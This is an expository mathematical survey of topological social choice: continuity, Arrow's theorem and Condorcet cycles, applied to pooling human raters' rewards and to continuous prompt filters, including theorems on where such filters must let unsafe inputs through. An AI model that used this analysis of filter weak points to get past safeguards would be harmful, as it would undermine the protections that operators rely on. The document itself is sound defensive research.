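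Including indifference helps only if weak preferences connect it to the other preferences. Adding it as a separate point leaves the hole in the circle. Lauwers describes an attempt by Le Breton and Uriarte to avoid this problem by changing which preferences count as close. Their rule adds up the arrows and rescales the sum to length 1, or returns indifference if the sum is zero. The rule is continuous under their definition, but only because every preference counts as arbitrarily close to indifference. A tiny change in the arrows can still move the result from indifference to any direction.

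Rewards for a language model can record strengths of preference in the same way. Suppose a developer estimates a separate reward function for each human rater. For a prompt with three possible responses A, B and C, each rater's rewards form a list of three numbers. If one rater's rewards are r = (1, 0, −1) and another's are −r = (−1, 0, 1), the average is (0, 0, 0). Averaging combines their preferences continuously and fairly, but all three responses tie, so the average doesn't determine which one the model should give.

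The difficulty has moved from combining preferences to choosing an action. If the second rater's rewards weaken to (−0.98, 0, 0.98), the average is (0.01, 0, −0.01) and A is best. If they strengthen to (−1.02, 0, 1.02), C is best. A model that always gives the highest-scoring response therefore jumps from A to C, and the same kind of jump occurs at any tie. A KL penalty makes the change gradual, but an average reward of zero then leaves the starting model unchanged, so the model's existing tendencies determine which rater's preferred response is more likely.

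Developers usually pool all the raters' comparisons instead and fit one score to each response. Halpern and colleagues explain that, with unlimited data and no restrictions on the scores, these scores rank responses by Borda score, the probability that a random rater prefers the response to a randomly drawn alternative. If half the raters rank the responses in one order and half in the reverse, every Borda score is one half, so pooling produces the same complete tie.

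Near such a tie, the fitted scores change gradually. With two responses, A and B, if a share s of raters prefers A, the fitted score of A minus that of B is ln(s/(1 − s)), which is 0.04 when s is 51% and −0.04 when s is 49%. But according to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent deployments first replace the raters' judgments on each pair with the majority's preference. The training data then switch from always favouring A to always favouring B as s falls below 50%.

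Another drawback of averaging separate rewards is that it gives more weight to raters who use larger numbers. If the second rater's rewards were (−10, 0, 10), the average would be (−4.5, 0, 4.5), and the first rater would hardly affect it. A developer could prevent this by subtracting each rater's mean reward from that rater's list and rescaling the result to length 1. For three responses, the rescaled lists form a circle. Their average can still lie anywhere in the disc inside that circle, so averaging remains continuous.

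The hole comes back if the developer also rescales the combined reward to length 1. Take a first rater with rewards (0.707, 0, −0.707) and a second who almost exactly disagrees:

| Second rater's rewards (A, B, C) | Combined reward after rescaling |
|---|---|
| (−0.700, −0.014, 0.714) | (0.41, −0.82, 0.40) |
| (−0.714, 0.014, 0.700) | (−0.40, 0.82, −0.41) |

The second rater's scores change by less than 0.03, but response B, which both raters consider average, goes from clearly worst to clearly best. Any way of combining the lists that treats raters equally and respects unanimity must have such a jump somewhere, because the inputs and outputs both lie on a circle. The same obstacle applies to Chichilnisky's rescaled utilities.

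### Rankings with ties

People often rank a few options without saying how strongly they prefer one to another. *A Topological Condition for Aggregation on Weak Preference Domains* (2026) extends the theorem to such rankings and allows ties. Three options have six strict rankings and six with one tie, excluding the complete tie. The paper represents each strict ranking as an arc and each ranking with a tie as a point where two arcs meet, so that the arcs and points form a circle. For example, the point "a and b tie, both above c" joins the arcs a > b > c and b > a > c. With n options, the rankings form a sphere of dimension n − 2.

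Since the set of rankings is finite, the paper replaces continuity with a condition called face-monotonicity. If some people replace strict comparisons with ties, the group's ranking may change only by replacing strict comparisons with ties. A rule that meets this condition gives a continuous rule on the corresponding space, so Weinberger's theorem applies. If a unanimous, anonymous and face-monotonic rule exists for even one number of people above 1, every connected piece of the space must be contractible. So if neither individuals nor the group may be completely indifferent, no such rule exists on the set of all rankings of three or more options. It remains open whether contractibility is also sufficient.

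The paper shows that the Borda count breaks the condition. Three committee members rank proposals a > b > c, b > c > a and c > a > b, giving 2, 1 and 0 points to their first, second and third choices. Each proposal gets 3 points, and a fixed priority breaks the tie as a > b > c. If the first member instead reports a tie between a and b, the scores become 2.5, 3.5 and 3, and the group's ranking becomes b > c > a. If the top two proposals advance, a first member who is indifferent between a and b gains by pretending to prefer a, because a and b then advance instead of b and c.

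Face-monotonicity prevents this, but it also excludes ordinary majority voting when ties are possible. If one person prefers a to b and another prefers b to a, the vote is tied. If the second person then becomes indifferent, a wins, so the group gains a strict comparison because someone gave one up. The impossibility is therefore less relevant to everyday voting rules than the continuous theorem might suggest.

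Restricting the rankings can again make a rule possible. Suppose everyone puts the same option last, as when people rank several houses above having no house. Each ranking gives one or more ways to split the options into a higher and a lower set, and the group's ranking can keep only the splits that everyone shares. This rule is unanimous, anonymous and face-monotonic, but it discards a lot of information. If two people rank a > b > c > d and b > c > a > d, the only shared split puts d below the rest, so the group is indifferent between b and c even though both people prefer b to c.

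The same construction works for unrestricted rankings if the group may return a complete tie. Like the centre of the disc, the complete tie fills the hole but doesn't select an option.

For single-peaked rankings of a low, medium and high tax rate, the paper gives a rule that discards less. Nobody may rank the medium rate strictly last, which removes two arcs and the point between them from the circle. The nine remaining rankings form a line, from "low first, the others tied" to "high first, the others tied". The rule numbers them 1 to 9 and takes the median, adding a vote for 5 if the number of people is even. If one person ranks low > medium > high (number 2) and another high > medium > low (number 8), the result is number 5, with medium first and the other two tied. With more than three options, the space of single-peaked rankings is still contractible, but nobody knows whether a face-monotonic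 rule always exists.

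## Whether continuity is a fair requirement

The impossibility results for combining preferences assume that similar preference profiles should give similar outcomes. A designer who sees no reason for that assumption can ignore the results, so the assumption needs a defence.

### Errors in reports and measurements

The usual defence of continuity is that people make errors. Lauwers points out that if options vary continuously, nobody can distinguish two that are close enough, and that the same is true of smooth preferences. Someone who wants to travel at 37° may report 36°, or an official may misread the report, and the group's decision should not depend on such errors. The argument is weaker for a short list of candidates, because voters can easily tell the candidates apart, so two people who rank them differently clearly have different preferences.

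People who merge measurements also want continuity, and they can have it when the measurements lie on a line. Lauwers describes a result about readings where only the order matters, such as ratings from "poor" to "excellent". The merging rule must be continuous, treat all readings alike, return a value between the lowest and the highest, and give the same answer after any continuous, increasing relabelling of the scale. The only rules that qualify are those that always return the reading at a fixed rank, such as the lowest, the second lowest or the highest. With an odd number of readings, the median is one of these rules.

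Continuity is an imperfect safeguard against error, though. It guarantees only that the effect of an error vanishes as the error shrinks to zero. Suppose two people's preferred directions are independent and all directions are equally likely. Bisecting the shorter arc between them is discontinuous, but a 1° error in one person's direction can trigger the jump in only 0.6% of cases. Otherwise, the result moves by half a degree. Baigent's rule with t = 100 is continuous, but it multiplies small errors in the second person's direction by ten or more when the two directions are within about 4° of being opposite, which happens in 2.3% of cases. In the worst case, a small error changes the result more under the bisecting rule, because the jump reverses the result. Which rule is safer depends on how large the errors are and how harmful a reversal would be.

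### Changing what counts as close

Whether a rule is continuous also depends on the topology, the choice of which sets of preferences count as open. A rule is continuous if, for every open set of results, the profiles that lead to results in that set form an open set. With the usual open sets, this agrees with the ε-δ definition. Under the discrete topology, every set is open, so every rule is continuous.

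Baigent and P. Huang (1990), in *Topological Social Choice: Reply to Le Breton and Uriarte*, conclude that Chichilnisky's theorem must restrict the topologies it covers. The restriction is mild. According to Lauwers, Chichilnisky and Heal observe that the theorem needs only the linear preferences to have their ordinary closeness, under which directions 1° apart are closer than directions 10° apart. A critic can reject this and adopt the discrete topology, but a 1° error in a person's report may still reverse the result.

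Le Breton and Uriarte's rule adds everyone's arrows and rescales the sum, or returns indifference when the arrows cancel. The rule is continuous because the only open set that contains indifference in their topology is the whole space. Every profile leads to a result in that set, so the condition for continuity holds there automatically. Every other open set is an ordinary open set of directions, and the condition holds for these because the rescaled sum varies continuously wherever the sum is not zero. Continuity in this topology therefore does not constrain the rule at profiles where the arrows cancel, and the result can still reverse there.

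In this topology, a sequence can also have more than one limit. A group preference that stays at north forever converges to both north and indifference. Mathematicians usually exclude such spaces by requiring the Hausdorff property, which means that any two distinct points have neighbourhoods that don't overlap. Lauwers notes that, according to Le Breton and Uriarte, the topology Chichilnisky used for preferences with points of indifference also lacks this property.

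Le Breton and Uriarte also obtained positive results with the topology of closed convergence, which is popular in economics. Baigent and P. Huang explain that it appeals to economists because it is the weakest Hausdorff topology that makes consumers' demand upper hemicontinuous, so consumers who would buy similar things from every budget have similar preferences. They doubt that this reason applies to social choice, where people judge how well off society would be rather than choose from budgets. They find no better justification for Chichilnisky's topologies, and they recommend finite sets of options instead, where the distance between two rankings can be how much they disagree.

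Chichilnisky replied in *Social choice and the closed convergence topology* (1991), which proves that three spaces of preferences are contractible. One consists of smooth preferences with a single best point inside the set of options. Her theorem with Heal predicts positive results on such spaces. With two or more goods, none of the three spaces contains any linear preferences, so these results concern different preferences from the impossibility on the circle and do not contradict it.

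### Scores that vary continuously and rankings that jump

Wu-Hsiung Huang's *Is a continuous rational social aggregation impossible on continuum spaces?* (2008) argues that aggregation does not cause the discontinuity. Huang splits a rule into two steps. The first turns the profile into a collective utility function, which scores every option. The second discards the scores and keeps only the ranking. He proves that infinitely many continuous rules can perform the first step while treating everyone equally and satisfying a strong Pareto condition.

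The theorem holds for sets of options such as a solid cube or ball. Each person's preference must be complete, transitive and continuous, and each set of equally good options must have a well-defined volume, which may be zero. Preferences count as converging to a limit if two conditions hold:

- Every strict preference in the limit eventually appears in the sequence.
- The sets of equally good options approach those of the limit.

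In Huang's construction, a person's score for option x is the volume of the options worse than x, plus 1. The volume leaves out any solid region of options that the person finds equally good, because otherwise the score could jump when such a region forms. The collective score can be the average of the individual scores.

Suppose two people are choosing a picnic spot in a round field of area 1. One wants to be as far east as possible, so her score for a spot is 1 plus the area to the west of it. The other wants to be as far west as possible, so his score is 1 plus the area to the east. Their scores for every spot add up to 3, so the average is 1.5 everywhere. If the second person's preferred direction turns by 1°, the average for each spot changes by at most 0.006. But the spot with the highest average is now at the northern or southern edge, depending on which way the direction turned.

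The jump therefore occurs when the scores are converted into a ranking. Huang gives an example in which the options are numbers between 0 and 1. As n grows, the scores x/n approach zero for every option, which represents complete indifference. The scores (1 + 1/n)x approach x, which ranks larger numbers higher. Yet both sequences represent the same ranking at every n, so in a topology that allows only one limit, the rankings cannot converge to both results.

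Huang shows that if we keep only the first of the two convergence conditions, the second step is also continuous, so continuous rules for rankings exist. Complete indifference contains no strict preferences, so every sequence of preferences converges to it under this weaker definition. The topology is therefore not Hausdorff, and Huang concedes that this may make it a poor model. He also proves that the set of best options can vary upper hemicontinuously, but this doesn't guarantee a continuous choice of one option. In the picnic example, every spot is best when the two people want exactly opposite directions. A slight change away from that profile leaves only one best spot, which is in the north or the south depending on which way the profile changes.

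Huang is right that combining scores can be continuous and fair. But his theorem doesn't help a group that has to pick one spot, and the scores depend on a convention. Except where people are indifferent across whole regions, the average score minus 1 is a continuous version of the Borda score. It shares the Borda score's weakness that adding land at the eastern end of the field can change how the group ranks two spots that were already there.

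### A ring with finitely many sites

If there are finitely many options and preferences, a designer can reasonably use the discrete topology. But the concern about small errors remains, and it can be stated without topology. Lauwers describes Baryshnikov's beach party problem, in which n people choose one of k picnic sites around a lake. The rule must be anonymous and unanimous, and if one person switches their preference to a neighbouring site, the chosen site may move by at most one. No such rule exists if k is greater than 2n.

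For two people and five sites, the reason is a discrete version of the degree argument. Suppose each person's wish moves one site clockwise, one after the other, and then each moves back. The result takes at most four steps and ends where it began, so it cannot have circled the ring of five. So adding such a detour to a longer trip never changes how many laps the result makes. If both wishes go once round the lake together, the result makes one lap. By anonymity, each person must contribute half a lap, which is impossible.

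The argument fails with four sites, where a rule does exist. Call the sites north, east, south and west. When two people disagree, they go east, with two exceptions. If one wants south and the other west, they go south, and if one wants west and the other north, they go north. Whenever one person's wish moves by one site, the result moves by at most one site. The impossibility can therefore disappear on a coarse grid, but it returns on a finer one.

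Baigent proposed a much stronger condition in 1987. If one profile is closer than another to a given profile, its result must be at least as close to the given profile's result. This conflicts with anonymity and unanimity even for two people. Suppose p and q are different preferences. The profile (p, p) is closer to (p, q) than (q, p) is, because it changes one person's preference instead of two. By anonymity, (q, p) gives the same result as (p, q), so (p, p) must give that result too. By unanimity, (p, p) gives p, so the result for (p, q) must be p. The same argument with (q, q) shows that it must be q, which is a contradiction. The condition seems too strong, since it also compares large changes, and Lauwers notes that later work obtained positive results by relaxing it.

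### Arrow's theorem on a ring of triangles

Arrow's theorem concerns rankings of at least three options and has no continuity condition. It shows that only a dictatorship meets both the Pareto condition and independence, under which the group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two. Lauwers explains how Baryshnikov used topology to derive this theorem in 1993.

Baryshnikov's construction has one point for each statement "i > j", meaning that option i ranks above option j. If some strict ranking satisfies several statements, a segment, triangle or higher-dimensional equivalent joins their points. With three options, the points can be drawn as the corners of two triangles, one inside the other. The outer triangle has corners a > b, b > c and c > a, and the inner one has corners b > a, c > b and a > c. No ranking satisfies all three statements at the corners of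 either triangle, because they form a Condorcet cycle, a loop of preferences. The six possible rankings fill the gap between the two triangles. The ranking a > b > c, for example, fills the triangle with corners a > b, b > c and a > c. Two rankings' triangles share an edge if the rankings differ by one swap of neighbouring options, so the six triangles form a closed ring, which can shrink to a circle.

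With k options, the construction has the shape of a sphere of dimension k − 2, which for four options is an ordinary sphere. Each statement "i is above j" corresponds to the set of all lists of k numbers whose i-th number exceeds the j-th. These sets cover every list except those whose numbers are all equal, and any overlap between them is convex. The nerve theorem then implies that the construction has the same shape as the space the sets cover. That space is k-dimensional space with a line removed, which can shrink to a sphere of dimension k − 2.

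A similar construction for profiles has one point for each pair of options and each way of dividing the people into those who prefer one option and those who prefer the other. Under independence, the rule sends each of these points to a single point of the ring, and compatible statements about individuals lead to compatible statements about the group. The rule therefore extends to a continuous map, so independence provides the continuity that Chichilnisky has to assume.

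The proof for three options then follows a loop through three points:

1. Everyone ranks a above b.
2. Everyone ranks c above a.
3. Exactly the people in some set S rank b above c.

Any two of these statements are compatible, but all three together would give the members of S a cycle. The Pareto condition sends the first two points to a > b and c > a. If the group ranks b above c, this makes a Condorcet cycle, so the loop goes once round the ring. If the group ranks c above b, the three statements form the ranking c > a > b, and the loop only goes round the edge of a filled triangle, which counts as zero laps.

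As on the circle, the number of laps for S is the sum of its members' individual numbers. When S contains everyone, the Pareto condition makes this sum 1. Each person's number is 0 or 1, so exactly one person has the number 1. The group therefore ranks b above c exactly when that person does. The same numbers apply to the other pairs, so this person is a dictator.

Discreteness thus doesn't remove the problem if the rule must satisfy independence. Many voting methods, including the Borda count, avoid Arrow's conclusion by giving up independence. Restricting the allowed rankings can also avoid it. For example, the single-peaked rankings with b in the middle fill a strip of only four triangles, which is contractible, and majority voting works for them when the number of voters is odd.

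Holes in the set of allowed profiles do not always force a dictator, however. Rajsbaum and Raventós-Pujol (2022), in *A Combinatorial Topology Approach to Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, describe a restricted set of profiles that is not contractible but still allows a rule without a dictator, which refutes a conjecture of Baryshnikov's. They also prove Arrow's theorem for two voters and three options by counting how often a closed curve winds around a point. Okura (2024), in *A topological proof of Terao's generalized Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, extends the topological approach from rankings to the regions into which suitable collections of planes divide a space.

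### Condorcet cycles and surfaces with a twist

Ordinary majority voting can produce Condorcet cycles. If three voters rank a > b > c, b > c > a and c > a > b, majorities of two to one prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a. Livson, Pritam and Prokopenko add such cycles to Baryshnikov's ring in *Condorcet's Paradox as Non-Orientability* (2026).

In some settings a cycle is valid. In rock-paper-scissors, each option beats one of the others and loses to the other. Allowing the two possible cycles adds two triangles, which close the ring on both sides and turn it into a sphere.

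A group ranking must be transitive, so a cycle is a contradiction. If a > b and b > c, then a > c, but the cycle also contains c > a. Repeating this reasoning derives every comparison and its reverse, so each of the two cycles implies the other. Livson and colleagues therefore treat the cycles as the same object and glue the two edges of the ring together. The gluing needs a twist because the cycles run through the options in opposite directions. The result is a Klein bottle, or a projective plane if the model also includes the contradictory cycle itself. Both surfaces are non-orientable, meaning that a clockwise arrow can travel along some path and return anticlockwise, as on a Möbius strip.

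Livson and colleagues restate Arrow's theorem as a claim about whether a surface built from the voting rule is orientable. This gives the contradiction a geometric form, but it doesn't weaken any of Arrow's conditions or offer a new way to avoid them. The surface's twist also depends on the decision to treat the two cycles as one contradiction.

### Prompts, vectors and probabilities

A language model can be described as a discrete system or as a continuous one, and different theorems apply to each. Its vocabulary is finite and its prompts have a maximum length, so there are only finitely many possible prompts. But inside the model, each token becomes an embedding, a list of real numbers. The model computes a probability for every possible next token and must then output one token.

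| Step | Inputs | Outputs | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to response | Separate points | Separate points | Every rule is continuous, so continuity excludes nothing |
| Embeddings to probabilities | Connected space | Convex set | A continuous rule takes all intermediate values, and its slope matters |
| Probabilities to most likely token | Connected space | Separate points | The choice must jump, and it does so at ties |
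| Raters' rankings to one ranking | Finite set | Finite set | Arrow's theorem applies if the rule must satisfy his conditions |

Suppose a model must refuse one prompt and answer another. If the model is continuous, its probability of refusing passes through every intermediate value, including 50%, along the straight line between the two prompts' embeddings. But the points between those embeddings need not correspond to any prompt. Marro and colleagues note that the valid embeddings form a finite set, and a continuous function can take any chosen values at finitely many separate points. Continuity alone therefore doesn't force a language model to mishandle any actual prompt. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a robot that must steer around an obstacle, because its sensors can return the values in between.

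Marro and colleagues tested how language models respond to inputs that no user could type. A transformer's attention step takes a weighted average over tokens, and they multiplied each token's weight by a "duration". Setting every duration to 1 gives the ordinary model. They asked Llama 3 8B how many fruits are mentioned in a sentence that repeats the word "apple" four times, and gradually reduced the total duration of the four words from 4 to 1. The most likely answer went from 4 through 3 and 2 to 1, and the probabilities changed gradually in between. On 200 similar counting tasks, the models gave on average 190% more distinct answers than they would have if only the number of tokens mattered. They also asked Llama 2 13B to add 24 and 13. As the duration of "13" shrank, the predicted first digit of the sum changed from 3 to 2, as if the model were adding a one-digit number.

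Points between the embeddings of two tokens also have a meaning for the model, which can differ from the meaning of either token. So the continuous description captures something about how these models work, even though users only supply the discrete points. But the experiments don't show that a model must give a bad response to some ordinary prompt. Also, only the probabilities change gradually in them. A model that always gives its most likely answer switches its answer abruptly from 4 to 3 when the two probabilities cross.

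For real prompts, the practical limit is how steeply the model's output can change. If the embeddings of two prompts are 0.01 apart, and the model must refuse one at most 5% of the time and the other at least 95% of the time, its refusal probability must have a Lipschitz constant of at least 90. Long prompts can make this harder. If attention spreads evenly over 1,000 tokens, changing one token changes the average by only about a thousandth of the difference between the old and new tokens' contributions. When changing a single word, such as "not", should reverse the answer, the rest of the network must magnify that small change.

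## Continuous filters that correct unsafe inputs

A developer who cannot make a model respond safely to every prompt can put a filter in front of it that rewrites unsafe prompts into safe ones and leaves safe prompts alone. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, give a computer-checked proof that no continuous filter can do this perfectly. How much their theorem rules out depends on whether an input exactly at the safety threshold counts as safe.

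Let X be the space of inputs. A continuous function f gives each input a score, which measures how far the model's response departs from the desired behaviour. An input is safe if its score is below a threshold τ and unsafe if its score is above τ. A filter is a rule D that maps X to itself. The theorem says that if X is connected and contains both safe and unsafe inputs, no filter has all three of these properties:

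- D is continuous.
- D leaves safe inputs unchanged, so D(x) = x whenever f(x) < τ.
- D makes every output strictly safe, so f(D(x)) < τ for every x.

A filter with the last two properties is a selection that returns one acceptable output for each input. The only acceptable output for a safe input is the input itself, while any safe output is acceptable for the other inputs. When an input at the threshold becomes even slightly safer, all but one of these outputs stop being acceptable, so the acceptable sets are not lower hemicontinuous and Michael's theorem does not apply.

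### Why the filter cannot stay below the threshold

Suppose the inputs are the numbers from 0 to 1, with f(x) = x and τ = 0.5. The filter returns x for every x below 0.5, so by continuity it must return 0.5 when the input is 0.5. That output has a score of exactly τ, so it is not strictly safe.

The general proof works in the same way. It requires X to be Hausdorff, as every space with a measure of distance is.

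1. The inputs that D leaves unchanged form a closed set. If such inputs converge to a point z, their outputs converge to D(z) by continuity. But the outputs are the inputs themselves, which converge to z, so D(z) = z.
2. Every safe input is in this set, so every limit of safe inputs is too.
3. The safe region is open because f is continuous. If it were also closed, X would split into two separate open parts, the safe region and the rest. Since X is connected, some limit z of safe inputs is not itself safe.
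4. The score of z is at most τ, because it is a limit of scores below τ. It is at least τ, because z is not safe. So f(z) = τ.
5. By step 2, D(z) = z, so the filter's output at z has score τ.

Bhatt and colleagues give a counterexample for each condition. On the line, a filter that returns x below 0.5 and 0 otherwise meets the other two requirements but is discontinuous at 0.5. A filter that replaces every prompt with the same safe prompt is continuous and always safe but makes the model useless. If X consists of two separate points, one safe and one unsafe, a filter that maps both to the safe point has all three properties.

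The theorem does not cover many ordinary safeguards because they are discontinuous. For example, a program that refuses unsafe prompts has an extra output, "refuse", which is separate from all prompts. A continuous map on a connected space could not pass some prompts through and refuse others. Bhatt and colleagues also exclude safety training, checks on the model's outputs and human review, none of which maps inputs to inputs.

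The theorem still holds if the filter may reword safe prompts without changing their scores. The difference f(D(x)) − f(x) is then zero at every safe input, so by continuity it is also zero at z. If the filter may change safe scores by up to ε, the theorem guarantees only that some output has a score of at least τ − ε. A continuous filter can stay within this limit and still have only strictly safe outputs. On the line, D(x) = min(x, 0.499) is an example. The only safe inputs it changes are those between 0.499 and 0.5, and it moves them by less than 0.001.

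### Clipping

The impossibility on the line also disappears if the threshold τ itself counts as safe. The filter D(x) = min(x, τ), which engineers call clipping, leaves the safe inputs (x ≤ τ) unchanged and lowers all others to τ. Because it is also continuous, it is a retraction onto the safe inputs.

Including the threshold makes the safe region closed and restores lower hemicontinuity. At a boundary input z, the only acceptable output is now z. A nearby safe input must stay where it is, while a nearby unsafe input can be sent to any safe point, including z. If the safe region is convex, Michael's theorem guarantees a retraction. In ordinary n-dimensional space, moving each unsafe input to the nearest safe point is such a retraction, with Lipschitz constant 1.

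Engineers already use such corrections on the outputs of neural networks. *SOC-Net* (Oh, Min and colleagues, 2026) adds a final layer that corrects any output violating given constraints. One of its tests concerns the forces at points of contact, where friction limits the sideways force. If the friction coefficient is 1, the sideways force cannot exceed the force pressing the surfaces together. Suppose the network outputs a pressing force of 1 and a sideways force of 3. The layer returns the nearest permitted pair, in which both forces are 2.

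These constraints allow equality, and the permitted outputs form a closed convex set. Oh and colleagues prove that the layer leaves permitted outputs unchanged and changes all others into permitted ones, whatever the network's weights are. The correction has a finite Lipschitz constant with respect to the network's original output, and that constant depends on the matrix that describes the constraints.

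The permitted set can also change with the situation, and a correction may then jump even though each set is convex. One common method gives a machine the smallest command that keeps it safe. *Continuity and Boundedness of Minimum-Norm CBF-Safe Controllers* (2023) identifies the states where this command can be discontinuous and shows that they depend only on the safe set, not on the function used to describe it.

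Convexity is sufficient but not necessary for a continuous filter. *RAYEN* (2023) describes another constraint layer and notes that it could be applied to star-shaped sets, in which a straight line from some central point to any other point stays inside the set. An L-shaped floor is star-shaped but not convex. A filter can move each point outside the floor straight towards a point in the corner of the L until it reaches the floor.

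### A safe region with a hole

Counting the threshold as safe does not help if the safe region has a hole. Suppose the inputs form a disc of radius 2, and an input is safe if it is at least 1 away from the centre. The safe region is then a ring that includes its inner edge, and the unsafe inputs fill the hole.

No retraction maps the disc onto the ring, for the same reason that no continuous rule always gets Lamport's aeroplane past the balloon. A retraction would leave every point on the inner edge where it is, so as the input went once round that edge, the output would go once round the hole. Shrinking the input's path to the centre would then shrink the output's path to a point, which is impossible without crossing the hole.

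The ring case also follows from the standard theorem, stated in the lecture notes *Retractions and Fixed Points*, that no retraction maps a disc onto its boundary circle. Moving each point of the ring straight out to the outer edge retracts the ring onto that circle. If the disc had a retraction onto the ring, following it with this outward map would give a retraction of the disc onto its boundary, which the theorem rules out.

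The failure is much worse than on the line, because any continuous filter that leaves the ring unchanged must send some input to each unsafe input in the hole, including the most dangerous one. If it missed one of them, y, we could push its outputs in the hole directly away from y to the inner edge, and the combined map would be the impossible retraction.

Allowing small changes to safe inputs doesn't help either. If the filter moves each point on the outer edge by less than 2, the disc's radius, the outputs for that edge still go once round the centre. By the shrinking argument, the filter then sends some input exactly to the centre.

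Such failures can still be rare. A filter can push unsafe inputs straight out to the inner edge unless they are within a small distance w of the centre, in which case it multiplies their distance from the centre by 1/w. This filter is continuous with Lipschitz constant 1/w, and its output is unsafe only for inputs closer to the centre than w. With w = 0.1, these inputs make up 1% of the hole's area. If the hole is a ball in n dimensions, their share is wⁿ. In 100 dimensions, a filter with a Lipschitz constant of only 2 (w = 0.5) returns unsafe outputs for less than one part in 10³⁰ of the hole.

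For a convex input space and a closed safe region made of finitely many simple pieces, a retraction exists exactly when the safe region is contractible. Given a retraction, we can shrink the input space to a safe point and apply the retraction at every stage, which shrinks the safe region to that point while staying inside the region. The converse is also used to construct fair aggregation rules on contractible preference spaces. The condition rules out safe regions that have holes or are disconnected. For instance, if only the two ends of an interval are safe, a continuous filter that leaves both ends unchanged must also output every unsafe value in between. The same problem arises for the vehicle that must pass an obstacle on different sides.

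In *Geometry-Preserving Neural Architectures on Manifolds with Boundary* (2026), a network plans a path through a rectangle with obstacles by repeatedly proposing the next position, and a projection moves the proposal back if it lands inside an obstacle. No continuous correction can cover the whole rectangle, but a planner that takes short steps doesn't need one. Moving a proposal to the nearest point on a round obstacle's edge is discontinuous only at the obstacle's centre, and no proposal from a safe position reaches the centre if each step is shorter than the radius. The correction applies only to positions, so the straight line between two of them can still cross an obstacle.

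Holes in the safe region can also make safe control easier. Suppose a continuous rule sets a system's velocity and keeps it inside a bounded, closed safe region with a smooth boundary. De Sa and Ames prove that if the region's Euler characteristic is non-zero, the velocity must be zero at some point in the region. For a connected region of the plane, the Euler characteristic is 1 minus the number of holes. A vehicle confined to a disc therefore has a point where it stops, but one confined to a ring can circulate forever.

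Nobody knows the shape of the safe region in a language model's input space. If unsafe inputs form islands surrounded by safe ones, the stronger obstruction applies to continuous filters on that space. If the safe region is contractible and includes its boundary, there may be no obstruction. Bhatt and colleagues' theorem holds in both cases because it concerns only what happens at the boundary.

### Finite sets of prompts

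Bhatt and colleagues also prove a version for finite sets, which uses no topology. If a filter leaves safe inputs unchanged and makes every output safe, it must send two different inputs to the same output. For any unsafe input u, the output D(u) is safe, so the filter leaves D(u) unchanged when it is the input. Both u and D(u) therefore produce the output D(u).

A filter has to merge unsafe inputs with safe ones to do its job, so this merging is hardly an obstacle. But Bhatt and colleagues point out that the model then receives prompts that don't show whether the originals were safe, so any system that logs or investigates attacks must read prompts before the filter changes them.

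To connect finite data with the continuous theorem, they use the Tietze extension theorem. Suppose researchers have measured the scores of finitely many prompts, some safe and some unsafe, and these prompts are points in a connected space with a measure of distance. Tietze's theorem provides a continuous function f on the whole space that agrees with every measurement. A related result, the McShane–Whitney theorem, provides one with a finite Lipschitz constant. If L is at least the largest slope between any two measured points, one such function is

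f(x) = the smallest value of g(p) + L·dist(x, p) over all measured prompts p,

where g(p) is the measured score of p. The main theorem then applies to f and any continuous filter on the whole space that leaves the safe region of f unchanged.

This argument doesn't show that a filter must fail on any actual prompt. If two prompts have scores of 0.2 and 0.8 and τ is 0.5, every continuous f that fits these scores reaches 0.5 somewhere between the prompts, but the location depends on f, and there may be no prompt there. A filter that only has to handle the two prompts can map both to the safe one. Any continuous extension of this filter to the whole space will change some points that f counts as safe, but those points aren't prompts that users can type.

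### The slope condition for a persistent unsafe region

The main theorem guarantees only that at least one output scores exactly at the threshold, and that output may be harmless. Bhatt and colleagues go further by assuming Lipschitz constants L for the score and K for the filter D. Since D leaves z unchanged, it maps an input at distance d from z to an output within Kd of z, whose score is therefore at least τ − LKd. For example, with L = 2 and K = 1, an input 0.01 away from z produces an output that scores at least τ − 0.02.

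Bhatt and colleagues also apply this bound to a chain of programs that process the filter's output, and predict that longer chains fail over a wider band of inputs. The Lipschitz constants of the steps multiply, so ten steps with constant 2 can have a combined constant of 1,024. But a larger constant weakens the lower bound on the score and allows larger failures without making them necessary.

Their strongest result gives conditions under which some outputs remain strictly unsafe. It uses a third constant, ℓ, the largest change in score per unit of distance along the filter's own moves:

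ℓ = the largest value of |f(D(x)) − f(x)| / dist(D(x), x) over all inputs that D moves.

(Strictly, ℓ is the least upper bound of these ratios, and it is 0 if D moves nothing.) An input x at distance d from z has an output at distance at most Kd from z, so the filter moves x by at most (K + 1)d. The move lowers the score by at most ℓ(K + 1)d. So if

f(x) > τ + ℓ(K + 1)d,

the output is still unsafe. The inputs that satisfy this inequality form an open set, so if there are any, they fill a region of positive volume. Such inputs exist if the score rises from z in some direction with a slope G greater than ℓ(K + 1).

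The difficulty is that ℓ depends on the filter. For clipping on the line, G, ℓ and K are all 1, so the condition would require 1 > 2. More generally, the condition cannot hold if any of the filter's moves is in a direction where the score changes at its maximum rate. In that case ℓ equals the score's Lipschitz constant, which G cannot exceed.

The condition holds for filters that move inputs in directions that barely lower the score. Suppose the score depends only on how far east an input is, and a filter moves unsafe inputs almost due north, at 89.5° from due west, the direction that lowers the score fastest. Then ℓ is only 0.0087 times G. The filter would have to move an input about 115 times as far as a filter that moves it due west to reach the threshold. If it moves inputs much less than that, many stay unsafe. The theorem therefore describes filters that lower the score too little,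 and it does not show that every continuous filter leaves a region of unsafe outputs.

Bhatt and colleagues describe the choice of K as a dilemma. If K is below G/ℓ − 1, there is a persistent unsafe region. If K is at or above that value, their theorem no longer rules out success. A K that large is a problem only if a steeper filter causes some other harm.

They estimate that the condition holds for the model Llama 3 8B, with G about 5, ℓ about 1 and K set to 1. But the filter they assume moves every input to the nearest safe one, which leaves no outputs above the threshold. The condition guarantees that there are some, so at least one of the three values must be wrong for this filter.

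### Tests on a grid of scores

To test the prediction, Bhatt and colleagues arranged prompts on a 25 × 25 grid according to two features of their wording and used GPT-4.1 to judge a model's responses. Their largest test, on GPT-3.5 Turbo, took 400 evaluations and filled 82 cells of the grid. Of these cells, 66 were strictly unsafe at τ = 0.5. The filters then moved cells around the grid of scores without rewriting any text.

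The first filter was the identity, which leaves everything unchanged. Its ℓ is 0, so the theorem predicts that every cell above the threshold will stay above it. The prediction had to be correct for this filter, and it was for all 66 cells.

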